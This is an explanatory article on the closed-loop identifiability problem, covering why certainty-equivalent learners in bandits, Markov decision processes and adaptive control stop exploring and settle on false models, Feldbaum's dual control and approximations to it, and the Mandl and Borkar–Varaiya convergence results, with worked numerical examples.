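# The closed-loop identifiability problem: why certainty-equivalent learners stop exploring and underestimate the reward they could get

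## What is a certainty-equivalent learner, and what can go wrong with it?

The closed-loop identifiability problem can arise when a method learns to control a system whose behavior is partly unknown. It affects methods that fit a model to data and use the model to choose actions, when those actions are the only source of new data. Such a method can settle on a false model and a poor course of action. Every later observation will then agree with the false model, because the method no longer takes the actions that would reveal the error. Control theorists analyzed the problem in the 1960s and 1970s. It also occurs in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards.

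### Terms and symbols

A controller that heats a room reads the *state* x(t), here the temperature, at each time step t and chooses an *action* u(t), the power of the heater. It receives a *reward* r(x, u), a number that might be a comfort score minus the cost of electricity, and the temperature then changes, partly by chance. A *policy* π is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as full power below 18 degrees and none otherwise. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, the system is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP.

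A *model* θ gives the probability θ(x, y, u) that taking action u in state x leads to state y, for every x, y and u. The learner does not know the true model, p. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, write J(θ, π) for the long-run average reward that policy π would earn if θ were true, and J\*(θ) for the highest such average over all policies. J\*(p) is therefore the highest long-run average reward that any policy could earn in the real system.

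*Regret* over T steps is the shortfall from that ceiling, T × J\*(p) minus the learner's expected total reward. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks toward zero, and the learner does as well as possible in the long run. Regret that grows in proportion to T means a constant average loss per step.

The simplest MDP has a single state, so nothing carries over from one step to the next and only the choice of action matters. This is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine, and its actions are called *arms*. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, illustrate it with a doctor who chooses a treatment for each patient. The doctor sees how the patient responds to the chosen treatment, but not how the same patient would have responded to another. They call this partial feedback.

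The last term is *likelihood*, which is the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. Suppose an arm has paid out on three of four tries, in a particular order. If its true chance of paying were 0.5, that sequence would have probability 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. If the chance were 0.75, the probability would be 0.75³ × 0.25, or about 0.11, and no other value makes the sequence more probable. The *maximum likelihood estimate* (MLE) is the model under which the observed data are most probable. For an arm that pays 0 or 1, it is the fraction of tries that paid 1.

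### The estimate-then-optimize loop

A certainty-equivalent learner estimates a model from its data and then acts as if the estimate were exactly true. It repeats three steps.

1. Fit. From all the data so far, compute the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂(t).
2. Plan. Find a policy that is optimal for θ̂(t), one that earns J\*(θ̂(t)) if the estimate is correct.
3. Act. Take the action which that policy prescribes in the present state, record the reward and the next state, add them to the data, and return to the first step.

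The learner never chooses an action for what it would reveal, so it gains information only as a by-product of trying to earn reward. In a bandit, the loop reduces to computing each arm's average reward so far and pulling the arm with the highest average. A learner that does this is called a *greedy learner*.

*The modularity of action and perception revisited* (2018) traces the idea to the econometrics of the 1950s, in work by Herbert Simon and Henri Theil. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) observes that deep reinforcement learning systems such as DreamerV3 have much the same structure. They train a neural network to predict the environment from stored experience, then improve the policy on trajectories that the network generates. Because the policy trains only on this generated data, it inherits the network's errors.

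Engineers like the loop because it splits one hard problem into two that they already know how to solve. Fitting a model to data is ordinary statistics. Finding the best policy for a known MDP is a planning problem, which dynamic programming solves by working backward from the last decision to the first. Each half has its own theory and software, and an engineer can replace one without changing the other. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) describes the approach as one of the most straightforward ways to control a system with unknown dynamics. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes the same philosophy as the basis of all adaptive control, the field that designs controllers which adjust themselves while running.

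Separating estimation from control has a respectable precedent. When an engineer knows the equations of a linear system with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, and is unsure only of its present state, the best estimator of the state and the best controller for a known state can be designed independently and still form the best possible combination. This classical result is called the separation principle, and nothing comparable holds in general when the equations themselves are unknown. *Adaptation and Parameter Estimation in Systems with Unstable Target Dynamics* attributes the strength of certainty equivalence to its "simplicity and relative independence of the stages of design", but calls the same feature its Achilles' heel, because the method ignores how control and estimation affect each other. Annaswamy and Fradkov write that their field has mostly responded by aiming first for a controller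 that keeps the system stable, then for good estimates of the unknown quantities, and only last for optimal performance.

### Two arms, one try each

A bandit with two arms is enough to show the problem. Each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The better arm gives 1 with probability 0.7, and the worse arm gives 1 with probability 0.5. A greedy learner, which doesn't know these probabilities, tries each arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the higher average reward. The first two tries have four possible outcomes.

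| Better arm | Worse arm | Probability | What the greedy learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | Pulls the better arm forever |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | Starts from a tie, and may settle on either arm |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | Pulls the worse arm forever |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | Starts from a tie at zero, and settles on whichever arm pays first |

The third row shows the classic failure. The better arm has an average of 0 and the worse arm an average of 1, so the learner pulls the worse arm. That arm's average soon drifts down toward 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because the first payment stays in the record. The better arm's average stays at 0 because only a pull could change it, so the learner never tries that arm again.

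Each pull of the worse arm loses 0.2 in expected reward, the difference between 0.7 and 0.5. With a 15% chance of landing in this row, expected regret is at least 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 per round for as long as the learner runs, or at least 30 after a thousand rounds and 30,000 after a million. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives the general form of this bound, which is the probability of getting stuck times the gap in reward times the number of rounds. A good bandit algorithm's regret grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, so doubling the length of a long run adds only a roughly constant amount.

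The 0.03 is a lower bound because the tied rows also contribute. If the learner breaks ties by tossing a fair coin, then after a start of two zeros the worse arm is the first to give a reward with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 0.35), or about 42%, and the learner gets stuck on it in the same way. This case alone raises the chance of permanent failure from 15% to about 21%.

A certainty-equivalent learner can get stuck on the worse arm even when that arm's payments have no noise. In a variant from Foster and Rakhlin, one arm always pays 1/2, so the learner's estimate of it is exact after one pull. The other arm pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. With probability 1/4, the second arm pays 0 on its first try, and the learner never pulls it again.

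Trying each arm more than once at the start makes bad luck rarer but does not remove the problem. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) cites earlier proofs that greedy learners get stuck with substantial probability even when they begin with many samples.

### Why running longer does not help

In most statistical problems, an unrepresentative early sample matters less as more data come in. Here, after a million rounds, the learner has about a million observations of the worse arm but still only one of the better arm. It keeps choosing the worse arm because its estimate for the better arm is too low, and only more observations of the better arm would correct that estimate.

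Checking the model against experience does not expose the error either. The learner's model says that the worse arm pays about half the time, and it does. An engineer who compared predictions with outcomes would find excellent agreement, improving every day. The model's only false statement, that the other arm pays nothing, concerns an action that nobody takes. (The model also puts the best available reward at 0.5 when it is really 0.7, and a later section explains why the error runs in that direction.)

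A learner that receives a fixed dataset has no influence over the distribution its examples come from, and its job is to predict further examples from that distribution. Foster and Rakhlin show that when the true model is among a finite set of candidates, the expected error of the maximum likelihood estimate, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, shrinks at least as fast as 1/T as the number of examples T grows. Fitting the data as well as possible is the most naive strategy, but in this setting it is close to the best one. Acting on the fitted model can work well too. For linear systems with quadratic costs, Mania and colleagues prove that once the estimation error is small, the loss from treating the estimate as the truth is at most proportional to the square of that error. But this bound applies only when the estimate is accurate, and a certainty-equivalent learner that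 gathers its own data has no general guarantee of getting an accurate one.

The learner's trouble comes from seeing only the payoff of the arm it pulls, not from the order in which data arrive. Suppose that after every round the two-armed machine showed what both arms would have paid, and the learner stayed as greedy as before. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, the chance that the better arm's average is no higher than the worse arm's after n rounds would be at most e^(−0.02n), or less than 1 in 20,000 by round 500. The total expected regret would be at most about 10, however long the learner runs. With partial feedback, the total passes 10 within a few hundred rounds and keeps growing.

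Background knowledge can have the same effect as the display. Slivkins and colleagues mention bandits in which the two arms' expected payments add up to a known number. If a learner knew that the sum was 1.2, every pull of the worse arm would also be evidence about the better one. As the worse arm's average settled near 0.5, the learner would estimate the other arm's expected payment at 0.7 and switch to it. Greedy learning can therefore succeed in some problems, but it fails when the actions it settles on give no information about the actions it has given up.

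### One difficulty, three names

Different fields encountered this problem separately and named it after different aspects. Mete and colleagues (2020) list the three usual names: the closed-loop identifiability problem, the dual control problem, and the problem of exploration versus exploitation.

The name "closed-loop identifiability problem", which emphasizes what the data cannot determine, comes from adaptive control and from system identification, the field that builds models of physical systems from measurements. A *closed loop* is the system together with the policy acting on it, and the policy affects which data arrive. In the heated room, if the controller always sets the power from the temperature by the same fixed rule, no analysis of the records can fully separate the effect of power from the effect of temperature. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (Wang, Lee and colleagues,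 2025) says, roughly, that a fixed control law may fail to excite the system in the directions the learner needs to observe.

The term "dual control" comes from the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum, who pointed out in 1960 that a controller of an uncertain system must both steer the system and investigate it. The machine learning phrase is "exploration versus exploitation", where exploiting means taking the action that now looks best and exploring means trying another to learn about it. Annaswamy and Fradkov equate identification with exploration and control with exploitation. The greedy learner in the example above exploits on every round and explores only by chance.

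## What would an ideal learner do, according to Feldbaum's dual control?

A greedy learner fails because it never pulls an arm just to learn its reward. The obvious fix is to count the information an action provides as part of its value. Feldbaum developed this idea in four papers between September 1960 and February 1961. *Dual control theory. I* (1960) introduced it and posed the problem of designing the statistically best controller of this kind. *Dual control theory. II* (1960) derived the optimal rule in general form. *Theory of dual control* (1961) applied the rule to two cases, holding a linear system steady and searching for the lowest point of a parabola, and *Dual control theory. IV* (1961) extended it to systems with memory. *Dual Control Revisited*, by the control theorist Anders Rantzer, summarizes Feldbaum's message that control should be "probing as well as directing".

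### Treating the belief as part of the state

The optimal rule comes from dynamic programming, which normally requires a known model. A learner that doesn't know the model still knows its own belief about it, and the laws of probability determine how each observation will change that belief. The learner can therefore treat its belief as a second part of the state. The *information state* is the pair (x, β), where x is the physical state and β(θ) is the probability the learner assigns to model θ. This pair contains everything in the past record that is relevant to the future.

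Let V_n(x, β) be the highest total reward that the learner can expect from the next n steps. Then

V_n(x, β) = max over u of { r(x, u) + Σ_y P(y | x, u, β) × V_{n−1}(y, β′) }.

Here P(y | x, u, β) is the probability of moving to state y, averaged over the models according to the learner's belief, and β′ is the belief after a Bayesian update on that move. The equation is the *Bellman recursion* for the information state. Its first term is the immediate reward, and its second is the value of everything afterward, including the better decisions that a sharper belief makes possible. An informative action raises the second term, so the recursion measures information in the same units as reward, and the learner needs no separate rule for exploring.

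A bandit with two candidate models illustrates the recursion. In a bandit, the payment is the observation. The learner knows that arm A pays 1 with probability 0.5. Arm B pays 1 with probability 0.8 if model H is true and 0.3 if model L is true. Suppose the learner gives H a probability of one third and has two pulls left. Arm B then pays 0.467 on average, so A looks better, and two pulls of A would earn 1.0 on average.

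Trying B first lowers the expected payment on the first pull by 0.033. B pays with probability 0.467. If it does, the learner's probability for H rises to 0.571 and B's expected payment rises to 0.586, so the learner stays with B. If B pays nothing, the probability of H falls to 0.125 and the learner switches to A. On average, the second pull is then worth 0.54, up from 0.5. This gain of 0.04 exceeds the first-pull loss of 0.033, so the optimal policy tries B first even though B's expected payment is initially lower than A's.

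### Why the recursion is too large to solve

The function V needs a value for every combination of state and belief. In the two-model bandit the belief is a single number, the probability of H. A Gaussian belief about n unknown parameters consists of n means and n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances. With four parameters that makes 14 numbers, and a table with 100 values of each would have 10²⁸ entries, before counting the physical state.

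Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, wrote that just storing V was a major difficulty, and put the practical limit at one or two unknown parameters. Åström blamed this difficulty for the despair that followed the intense interest in nonlinear stochastic control during the 1960s. Computers are far faster now, but each added parameter still multiplies the size of the table. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, computed an optimal policy for an illustrative problem with only one unknown parameter, and still used a grid of 121 means by 81 variances and searched 401 possible inputs at every point.

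### Where certainty equivalence is exactly right

The separation principle, mentioned earlier, marks out one important class of problems in which the learner can ignore all this. In *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control with known parameters, acting on the best estimate of the state as if it were the truth is exactly optimal. (Control theorists usually minimize a cost, which is just a reward with its sign reversed.)

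A system with one variable shows the reason. Let x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + noise, with a and b known, and let a noisy sensor measure x. The controller keeps an estimate x̂. Each input moves x by b u(t), and since b is known, the controller shifts x̂ by the same amount. The input therefore doesn't affect the error x − x̂. The expected value of x² equals x̂² plus the variance of the error, so the controller can change it only through x̂.

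An action has a *dual effect* if it changes future uncertainty as well as the state. In *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement*, Bar-Shalom (1985) attributes the LQG result to the absence of a dual effect, because past inputs to a linear system with known parameters and additive noise do not affect the accuracy of the state estimate.

Now let the gain b be unknown. The controller has an estimate b̂ with variance v. For simplicity, it observes x exactly. The noise has variance s². Applying an input u has two effects.

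- The next state has variance u²v + s². A larger input passes through the uncertain gain and makes the state harder to predict.
- After the controller has seen the next state, the variance of its belief about b falls from v to v s²/(s² + u²v). A larger input makes the gain better known, and an input of zero teaches the controller nothing about it.

The first effect is a reason for *caution*, which means acting more gently under uncertainty, and the second is a reason for *probing*, which means acting to learn more. Certainty equivalence ignores both and is no longer optimal, though a later section shows that the loss is often small in linear control.

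The gain matters more here than the other parameter, a. Rantzer (2026) points out in *Minimax optimal dual control* that a controller can learn how a system moves by itself just by watching, but can learn the effect of the input only by using it. A dual effect can also arise with no unknown parameters. Rantzer gives the example of an antenna that must point at a target. Signal strength shows how far off the antenna is but not on which side, so the controller has to turn it, perhaps the wrong way, to find out.

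### Probing and caution in a two-period problem

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured both effects in a problem small enough that they could search for the best first input by simulation. The state starts at zero and follows x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k) + c + noise for two periods. The values of a and c are known, but the gain b is uncertain and described by a Gaussian belief. The objective penalizes the squared state after each period and the squared inputs, so the controller must cancel the constant push c without using overly large inputs.

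For each candidate first input, Bar-Shalom and Tse ran 10,000 simulations. Each run drew a gain from the prior distribution, computed the first state, updated the belief and applied the best second input. (The second input needs caution but no probing, because there is no later decision to inform.) Every candidate was tested on the same random draws, so small differences in cost are meaningful.

They compared certainty equivalence with their own approximate dual controller and three other methods. One was *open-loop-optimal feedback*, which allows for present uncertainty but plans as if no more data will arrive. The other two were adaptive rules from the economists Elizabeth Chase MacRae and Gregory Chow. The table gives three of the seven cases.

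| Method | Case I: first input / cost | Case IV: first input / cost | Case VII: first input / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 2.53 / 18.16 | 0 / 24.10 | 0.34 / 0.656 |
| Open-loop-optimal feedback | 1.71 / 17.24 | 0 / 24.10 | 0.49 / 0.633 |
| MacRae's rule | 1.74 / 17.25 | 0 / 24.10 | −0.10 / 0.680 |
| Chow's rule | 2.00 / 17.40 | 0 / 24.10 | 0.32 / 0.659 |
| Approximate dual control | 1.33 / 17.35 | 2.40 / 18.70 | 0.08 / 0.681 |
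| Best first input found | 1.63 / 17.23 | 1.67 / 17.60 | 0.85 / 0.605 |

Caution matters more than probing in Case I. The controller's estimate of the gain is about −0.5, with a variance of 0.5, so even the sign is in doubt. A certainty-equivalent controller treats this estimate as exact and applies an input of 2.53. The uncertain gain then adds 2.53² × 0.5, or 3.2, to the variance of the next state. The best input, 1.63, adds only 1.3 and lowers the total cost by about 5%. The controller has little reason to probe because this input, chosen to control the system, already provides most of the information it needs. Bar-Shalom and Tse call this accidental learning.

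In Case IV the prior mean of the gain is zero. A certainty-equivalent controller treats the gain as exactly zero, so it applies no input in the first period, learns nothing about the gain and applies no input in the second. The state drifts under the constant push, and the cost is 24.10. Three of the four more sophisticated methods do the same. The best policy applies a first input of 1.67, though −1.67 would work equally well because the prior is symmetric about zero. This input reduces the variance of the gain from 0.5 to about 0.06. According to the problem's equations, it raises the first period's expected cost by about 1 and lowers the second's by about 7.5.

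Case IV is a simple example of the closed-loop identifiability problem. The model "the input has no effect" is false for almost every gain in the prior, but a controller that uses it takes the one action that can't show it is false.

Bar-Shalom and Tse found that no approximate method was best overall. Each of the four methods other than certainty equivalence had the lowest cost in at least one of the seven cases, sometimes only slightly, and in Case VII certainty equivalence did better than their own dual controller. They attributed the small differences partly to the short horizon, which leaves little time to use new information. They also wrote that caution outweighs probing in every case except Case IV, but their figures for Case VII suggest otherwise. In that case the first state carries no cost, so experimenting adds little to the total, and the best input is more than twice the certainty-equivalent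 one.

Wang and colleagues map the same tradeoff over a range of beliefs, for a problem without an end date. In their example, the input that minimizes immediate cost equals the parameter estimate. The long-run optimal input stays close to that value when the estimate is large or its variance is small. It is larger in magnitude when the estimate is near zero and the variance is large, because the input that minimizes immediate cost would then reveal little about the parameter.

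### How caution alone can switch a controller off

A controller that is cautious but does not probe can also fail. Suppose the target for the output bu + noise is 1, and the estimate b̂ of the gain b has variance v. Minimizing the expected squared error for the next step alone gives the *cautious controller*, u = b̂/(b̂² + v), whereas certainty equivalence gives u = 1/b̂. As b̂ approaches zero, the certainty-equivalent input grows without limit and the cautious input shrinks toward zero.

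With a variance v of 1 and an estimate b̂ of 0.5, the cautious input is 0.4. If the noise variance is also 1, the next observation reduces v to 0.86. With an estimate of 0.1, the cautious input is 0.099, and the observation reduces v only to 0.99. If the true gain also drifts, adding 0.05 to v between steps, v still falls to 0.91 when the estimate is 0.5. When the estimate is 0.1, v rises to 1.04, so the next input is smaller and the next observation gives even less information about the gain.

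Control theorists call this the *turn-off phenomenon*, the subject of Björn Wittenmark's 1971 report *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*. According to Åström, the input can stay at zero for long periods. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (DTU Compute, 2025), a Technical University of Denmark lecture, therefore recommends cautious controllers only for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so. In simulations Åström describes, the true dual controller avoided both turn-off and the huge inputs of certainty equivalence.

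A cautious controller represents its uncertainty correctly at every step and still gets stuck. An ideal controller also accounts for how its present action will change its later uncertainty.

### When an ideal learner stops exploring

Even a learner that solves the Bellman recursion exactly may never discover the truth. In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing*, the economist Michael Rothschild (1974) studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price and must choose from a finite set of prices. Each sale, or failure to sell, is evidence about demand at the price offered. Rothschild proved that a seller who follows the optimal policy, and who values future profits less than present ones, may settle on an inferior price for good. Economists later extended the result to much more general choices. A learner's beliefs always converge, but in some problems they do not converge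 to the truth even under the optimal policy.

The bandit with models H and L shows how this can be rational. Suppose a payment one round later counts 0.9 times as much as a payment now. Once the learner chooses A, it gets no new evidence about B, so its belief stays fixed and it chooses A forever. Each pull of B therefore continues a test that the learner could end by choosing A. Solving the recursion shows that the test is worth continuing as long as the probability of H exceeds about 13%. A learner that cared only about the next payment would choose B only if that probability exceeded 40%.

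Suppose H is true, so that B is the better arm, and the learner starts with even odds on H. If B fails on its first two pulls, the probability of H falls to 7.5% and the ideal learner gives B up. Counting other unlucky sequences, it abandons the better arm with a probability of about 8%. A certainty-equivalent learner that tried B first, and then acted on whichever model made the data more probable, would give B up if the first pull failed, and its overall probability of abandoning B would be about 41%.

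Either learner can settle on the wrong arm, and it then loses 0.3 a round in expected payment forever. Regret weighs all rounds equally, so by that standard both have failed. But the ideal learner stops testing because it has compared the immediate payment it would give up in another test with the expected benefit. If future payments matter more, it tests longer. When the discount factor is 0.99, its threshold for giving up on B is about 2%, and its chance of wrongly abandoning B is also below 2%. The certainty-equivalent learner's chance of doing so is 41% for every discount factor, because it never values the future benefit of a test.

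After it stops testing B, the ideal learner still gives H a probability of a few percent and would resume testing if trying B meant giving up less reward. The certainty-equivalent learner acts as if H were impossible. The term *incomplete learning* covers both outcomes, so it is somewhat misleading as a diagnosis. A learner that stops before finding the truth may have made a mistake, or may have reasonably decided that more testing was not worth the lost reward, and its final action alone does not show which.

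### Approximating the ideal

Engineers who want a dual controller must approximate the recursion. Bar-Shalom divides the approximations into two classes. *Passive* methods use all the data so far but plan as if no more will come. *Active* methods also predict how much future observations will reveal and how that depends on the present input, so only they can probe deliberately.

The approximate dual controller of Bar-Shalom and Tse is active. For each candidate input, it predicts the system's path and expands the future cost around that path to second order. The result is the sum of a deterministic cost, a caution term for uncertainty that the present input cannot reduce, and a probing term for uncertainty that it can reduce. The controller picks the input with the lowest total. In a test Tse and Bar-Shalom published in 1973, a 20-period problem with three state variables and six unknown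 parameters took about 45 seconds on a mainframe. An exact treatment with Gaussian beliefs would have needed a table indexed by 54 numbers.

The split also shows in advance whether a sophisticated method is worth using. Bar-Shalom studied a guidance problem of that size where only the final position mattered and control effort added little to the cost. Probing accounted for about 80% of the predicted cost, and an active controller had cut the cost by around 85% compared with certainty equivalence, though in only 20 runs. In one model of the US economy, caution dominated instead. In a larger one, the uncertainty hardly mattered, so certainty equivalence would have done almost as well.

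An active controller can also probe too much. Norman (1976), in *First Order Dual Control*, tested a version of dual control that needs less computation and was designed for large economic models. When the system had to hit a distant target in the final period, knowing the gain was valuable, and the method's average loss was 163, against 1,726 for certainty equivalence. In a problem with a nearer target and stronger dynamics, it did worse than a passive method that allowed for uncertainty, with an average loss of 20.5 against 15.9 over 300 runs. In one of those runs, the controller estimated the gain at 0.157 when it was really 1. It applied a probe of −8.1, which pushed the system far off course, because it had predicted a small disturbance using the same poor estimate that the probe was meant to correct.

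Many later designs are simpler. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, describes a common approach, which starts with a cautious controller and adds a term to its objective for the quality of the next parameter estimates. The term must depend on the current input, since otherwise it could not affect which input is chosen. Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark (1999), in *Analysis of Approximations to Dual Control*, say the core of a successful approximation is the ability to consider future changes in the parameters. In Rantzer's lecture, a controller for linear systems adds a probe directly to the ordinary input. The probe points in the direction that past inputs have explored least, and its size is proportional to the state's distance from zero, so it shrinks as the system settles.

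Since 2025, researchers have pursued both approximate and exact solutions. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) addresses a system that must find and follow an unknown best operating point. The expected squared distance to that point equals the squared distance to its predicted position plus the variance of the prediction. A controller that minimizes this sum therefore also explores, provided it predicts how its next input will change the variance. The method estimates both terms with an ensemble, a set of models whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) is part of related work that combines deliberate exploration with safety limits.

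Wang and colleagues prove that standard dynamic programming algorithms converge to the exact optimum in a linear problem with unlimited inputs and costs. To keep the proof manageable, they replace the Gaussian noise with noise that takes countably many values, and they leave open how much this changes the optimal policy.

Rantzer avoids the table of beliefs by planning for the worst case instead of averaging over models. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) gives an explicit formula for the optimal cost in one family of systems. *Minimax optimal dual control* extends the approach to systems with a single input whose effect is known only within certain bounds and could have either sign. The resulting policy is ordinary certainty equivalence when the data are good enough, and otherwise it adds a random component to the input.

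In a simulation of an unstable system that starts close to its stable direction, this controller does nothing for three steps because exploring is not yet worthwhile. At the fourth step it randomizes its input once, and the parameter estimates quickly approach the true values. The guarantee so far covers only systems with one input and known internal dynamics, but the result shows that a dual controller can be certainty-equivalent most of the time if it detects when the data are too poor to act on.

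## What does a certainty-equivalent learner end up knowing?

In some systems, a certainty-equivalent learner doesn't need to explore, because any action it takes produces the evidence that corrects its errors. In *Estimation and control in Markov chains*, Mandl (1974) studied certainty-equivalent learning in finite MDPs using minimum contrast estimation, a family of methods that includes maximum likelihood.

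### A condition that makes exploration unnecessary

Mandl's result rests on an *identifiability condition*, which Mete and colleagues state for a set Θ of candidate models. Any two different models θ and θ′ in Θ must make different predictions in every state under every action:

θ(x, ·, u) ≠ θ′(x, ·, u) for all x and u.

If this holds, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true model p, and the learner's long-run average reward is J\*(p).

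The condition works because every step then provides evidence, on average, against every false model. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(p, θ) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/θ(y)), is how much higher the log-likelihood of one observation drawn from p is under p than under θ, on average. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Under Mandl's condition, the divergence between the true model's distribution and each false model's is positive at every step. With finitely many models, states and actions, these divergences have a smallest value, so each false model's log-likelihood falls behind the true model's by at least that amount per step, on average.

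The bandit whose payment probabilities add up to a known 1.2 satisfies the condition. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, and a rival model puts both at 0.6. On average, each pull lowers the rival's log-likelihood relative to the true model's by 0.022 for the better arm and 0.020 for the worse one, so a greedy learner gets nearly the same evidence from either arm. After a thousand pulls, the data are usually at least 100,000 times more probable under the true model than under the rival.

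An ordinary bandit violates the condition. When nothing links the arms, Θ contains pairs of models that agree about one arm and differ about the other, such as (0.7, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.5). Pulling the second arm can never distinguish these two models. A linear system with an unknown gain has the same problem when the input is zero, as in Bar-Shalom and Tse's Case IV.

### What Borkar and Varaiya proved

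Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, worked out what happens without Mandl's condition. They take a finite set of models and attach a fixed policy to each one. The learner always follows the policy attached to its current maximum likelihood estimate. Borkar and Varaiya proved that the estimate converges to some model θ\*. If μ is the policy attached to θ\*, then

θ\*(x, y, μ(x)) = p(x, y, μ(x)) for all x and y.

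The learner ends up with the correct probability of every transition under the policy it has settled on, which is called *closed-loop identification*. The theorem doesn't cover other actions, and θ\* can be badly wrong about them.

The policy attached to a model does not have to be optimal for that model, so the theorem covers any rule that derives a policy from the current estimate alone. The limit θ\* is random, so two runs of the same learner in the same system can end at different models, one true and one false.

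### Why the estimate settles

For each model θ, the proof tracks Z(θ), the likelihood of the data so far under θ divided by their likelihood under the true model p. Each new transition from x to y under action u multiplies Z(θ) by θ(x, y, u)/p(x, y, u).

1. Given the past, the expected value of the next factor is Σ_y p(x, y, u) × θ(x, y, u)/p(x, y, u). The p's cancel, and the sum is 1. So the expected next value of Z(θ) is its present value, which makes it a *martingale*. This is true however the learner chooses u from the past data. (If θ allows transitions that are impossible under p, the sum is less than 1, and the argument still works.)
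2. Z(θ) is never negative. A standard theorem of probability says that a nonnegative martingale converges to a finite limit with probability one.
3. With finitely many models, states and actions, the factors can take only finitely many values. Z(θ) can therefore approach a positive limit only if, from some time on, every factor is exactly 1. In that case θ and p agree about every transition that still occurs. Otherwise Z(θ) goes to zero.
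4. The ratio for the true model is always 1, so no model with a ratio below 1 can be the maximum likelihood estimate. A model that keeps mispredicting sinks below that level for good.
5. The ratios of the surviving models stop changing, and so does their ranking. Given a fixed rule for ties, the estimate stays at one model θ\*, and the learner follows μ from then on. If the chain keeps returning to every state, every transition that is possible under μ keeps occurring, so θ\* and p must agree about all of them.

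Nothing in these steps penalizes a model for errors about actions that the learner has stopped taking. A formula from Mete and colleagues shows this directly. Apart from a term that is the same for all models, the log-likelihood of θ is

−Σ n(x, u) × KL(p̂(x, u), θ(x, u)),

where the sum runs over states and actions, n(x, u) counts how often the learner has taken action u in state x, and p̂(x, u) is the observed frequency of each next state. Every state–action pair adds a penalty in proportion to its visits. When the learner drops an action, the count for that action stops growing and the penalty freezes, even if it is a penalty against the truth that came from a few unlucky trials.

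### A machine with two kinds of repair

We can work out the limit exactly for a two-state chain. A machine is either running, which earns 1 per step, or broken, which earns 0. A running machine breaks with probability 0.2 at each step. When it is broken, its owner can patch or overhaul it at no cost, and the repair either works by the next step or fails. If a repair works with probability q, the machine runs for a fraction q/(q + 0.2) of the time in the long run.

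The learner considers three models. T is true, and D and E are false.

| Model | Patch works | Overhaul works | Best repair | Time running, according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.4 | 0.8 | Overhaul | 80% |
| D | 0.4 | 0.2 | Patch | 67% |
| E | 0.5 | 0.2 | Patch | 71% |

The models start tied, and the learner breaks ties in favor of T, so it begins by overhauling. Each overhaul multiplies Z(D) by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 if it works and by 0.8/0.2 = 4 if it fails. The expected factor is 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 4 = 1, as the first step of the proof requires. E makes the same predictions as D about overhauls, so each overhaul multiplies Z(E) by the same factor as Z(D).

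As soon as failed overhauls outnumber successful ones by one, Z(D) reaches 4 and the learner switches to patching. If that never happens, Z(D) goes to zero and the learner overhauls forever. The expected value of Z(D) stays at 1, so the probability that the learner switches is exactly 1/4.

Once the learner is patching, D and T make the same predictions about everything it sees, so Z(D) stays at 4 from then on. E loses an average of 0.02 in log-likelihood with each patch, and after a thousand patches Z(E) is usually below 1 in 100,000, so the estimate converges to D. The learner correctly believes that patches work 40% of the time and that the machine runs two thirds of the time. But it also believes that overhauls work 20% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, and it loses 0.13 per step as a result.

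The learner makes this permanent mistake on weak evidence. A Bayesian who started with equal belief in T and D would still give T a probability of 20%. The failure is common because a certainty-equivalent learner abandons a model as soon as a rival is even slightly ahead. If it kept overhauling until the evidence against T reached 100 to 1, its chance of wrongly giving up would be at most 1 in 100, by the same martingale argument.

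A small change to the estimator can also prevent the deadlock. In *Strong consistency of a modified maximum likelihood estimator for controlled Markov chains*, Doshi and Shreve choose at random, at each step, among the models that nearly maximize the log-likelihood. They prove that this identifies the true model under weaker conditions than earlier work had required. In the machine example, T's log-likelihood is only log 4, or about 1.4, below D's, so a learner that tolerates a gap of that size would sometimes pick T, overhaul the machine and get new evidence.

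### False models that do no harm

A learner that converges to a false model does not always lose reward. Suppose that Θ also contained a model in which patches work 10% of the time and overhauls 80%. A learner that settled on this model would be wrong about patches, but it would still follow the right policy of overhauling the machine.

Polderman (1986), in *A note on the structure of two subsets of the parameter space*, separates two properties a model can have. The first is that it correctly predicts how the real system behaves under the model's own optimal policy. A learner that adopts such a self-confirming model gets the data it expects, and in Polderman's words "we will never change our minds". The second is that the model has the same optimal policy as the real system. A learner that converges to a model with only the first property, such as D, keeps using the wrong policy. Polderman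 credits Borkar and Varaiya with observing this case and studies the set of models with each property for linear systems, which a later section covers.

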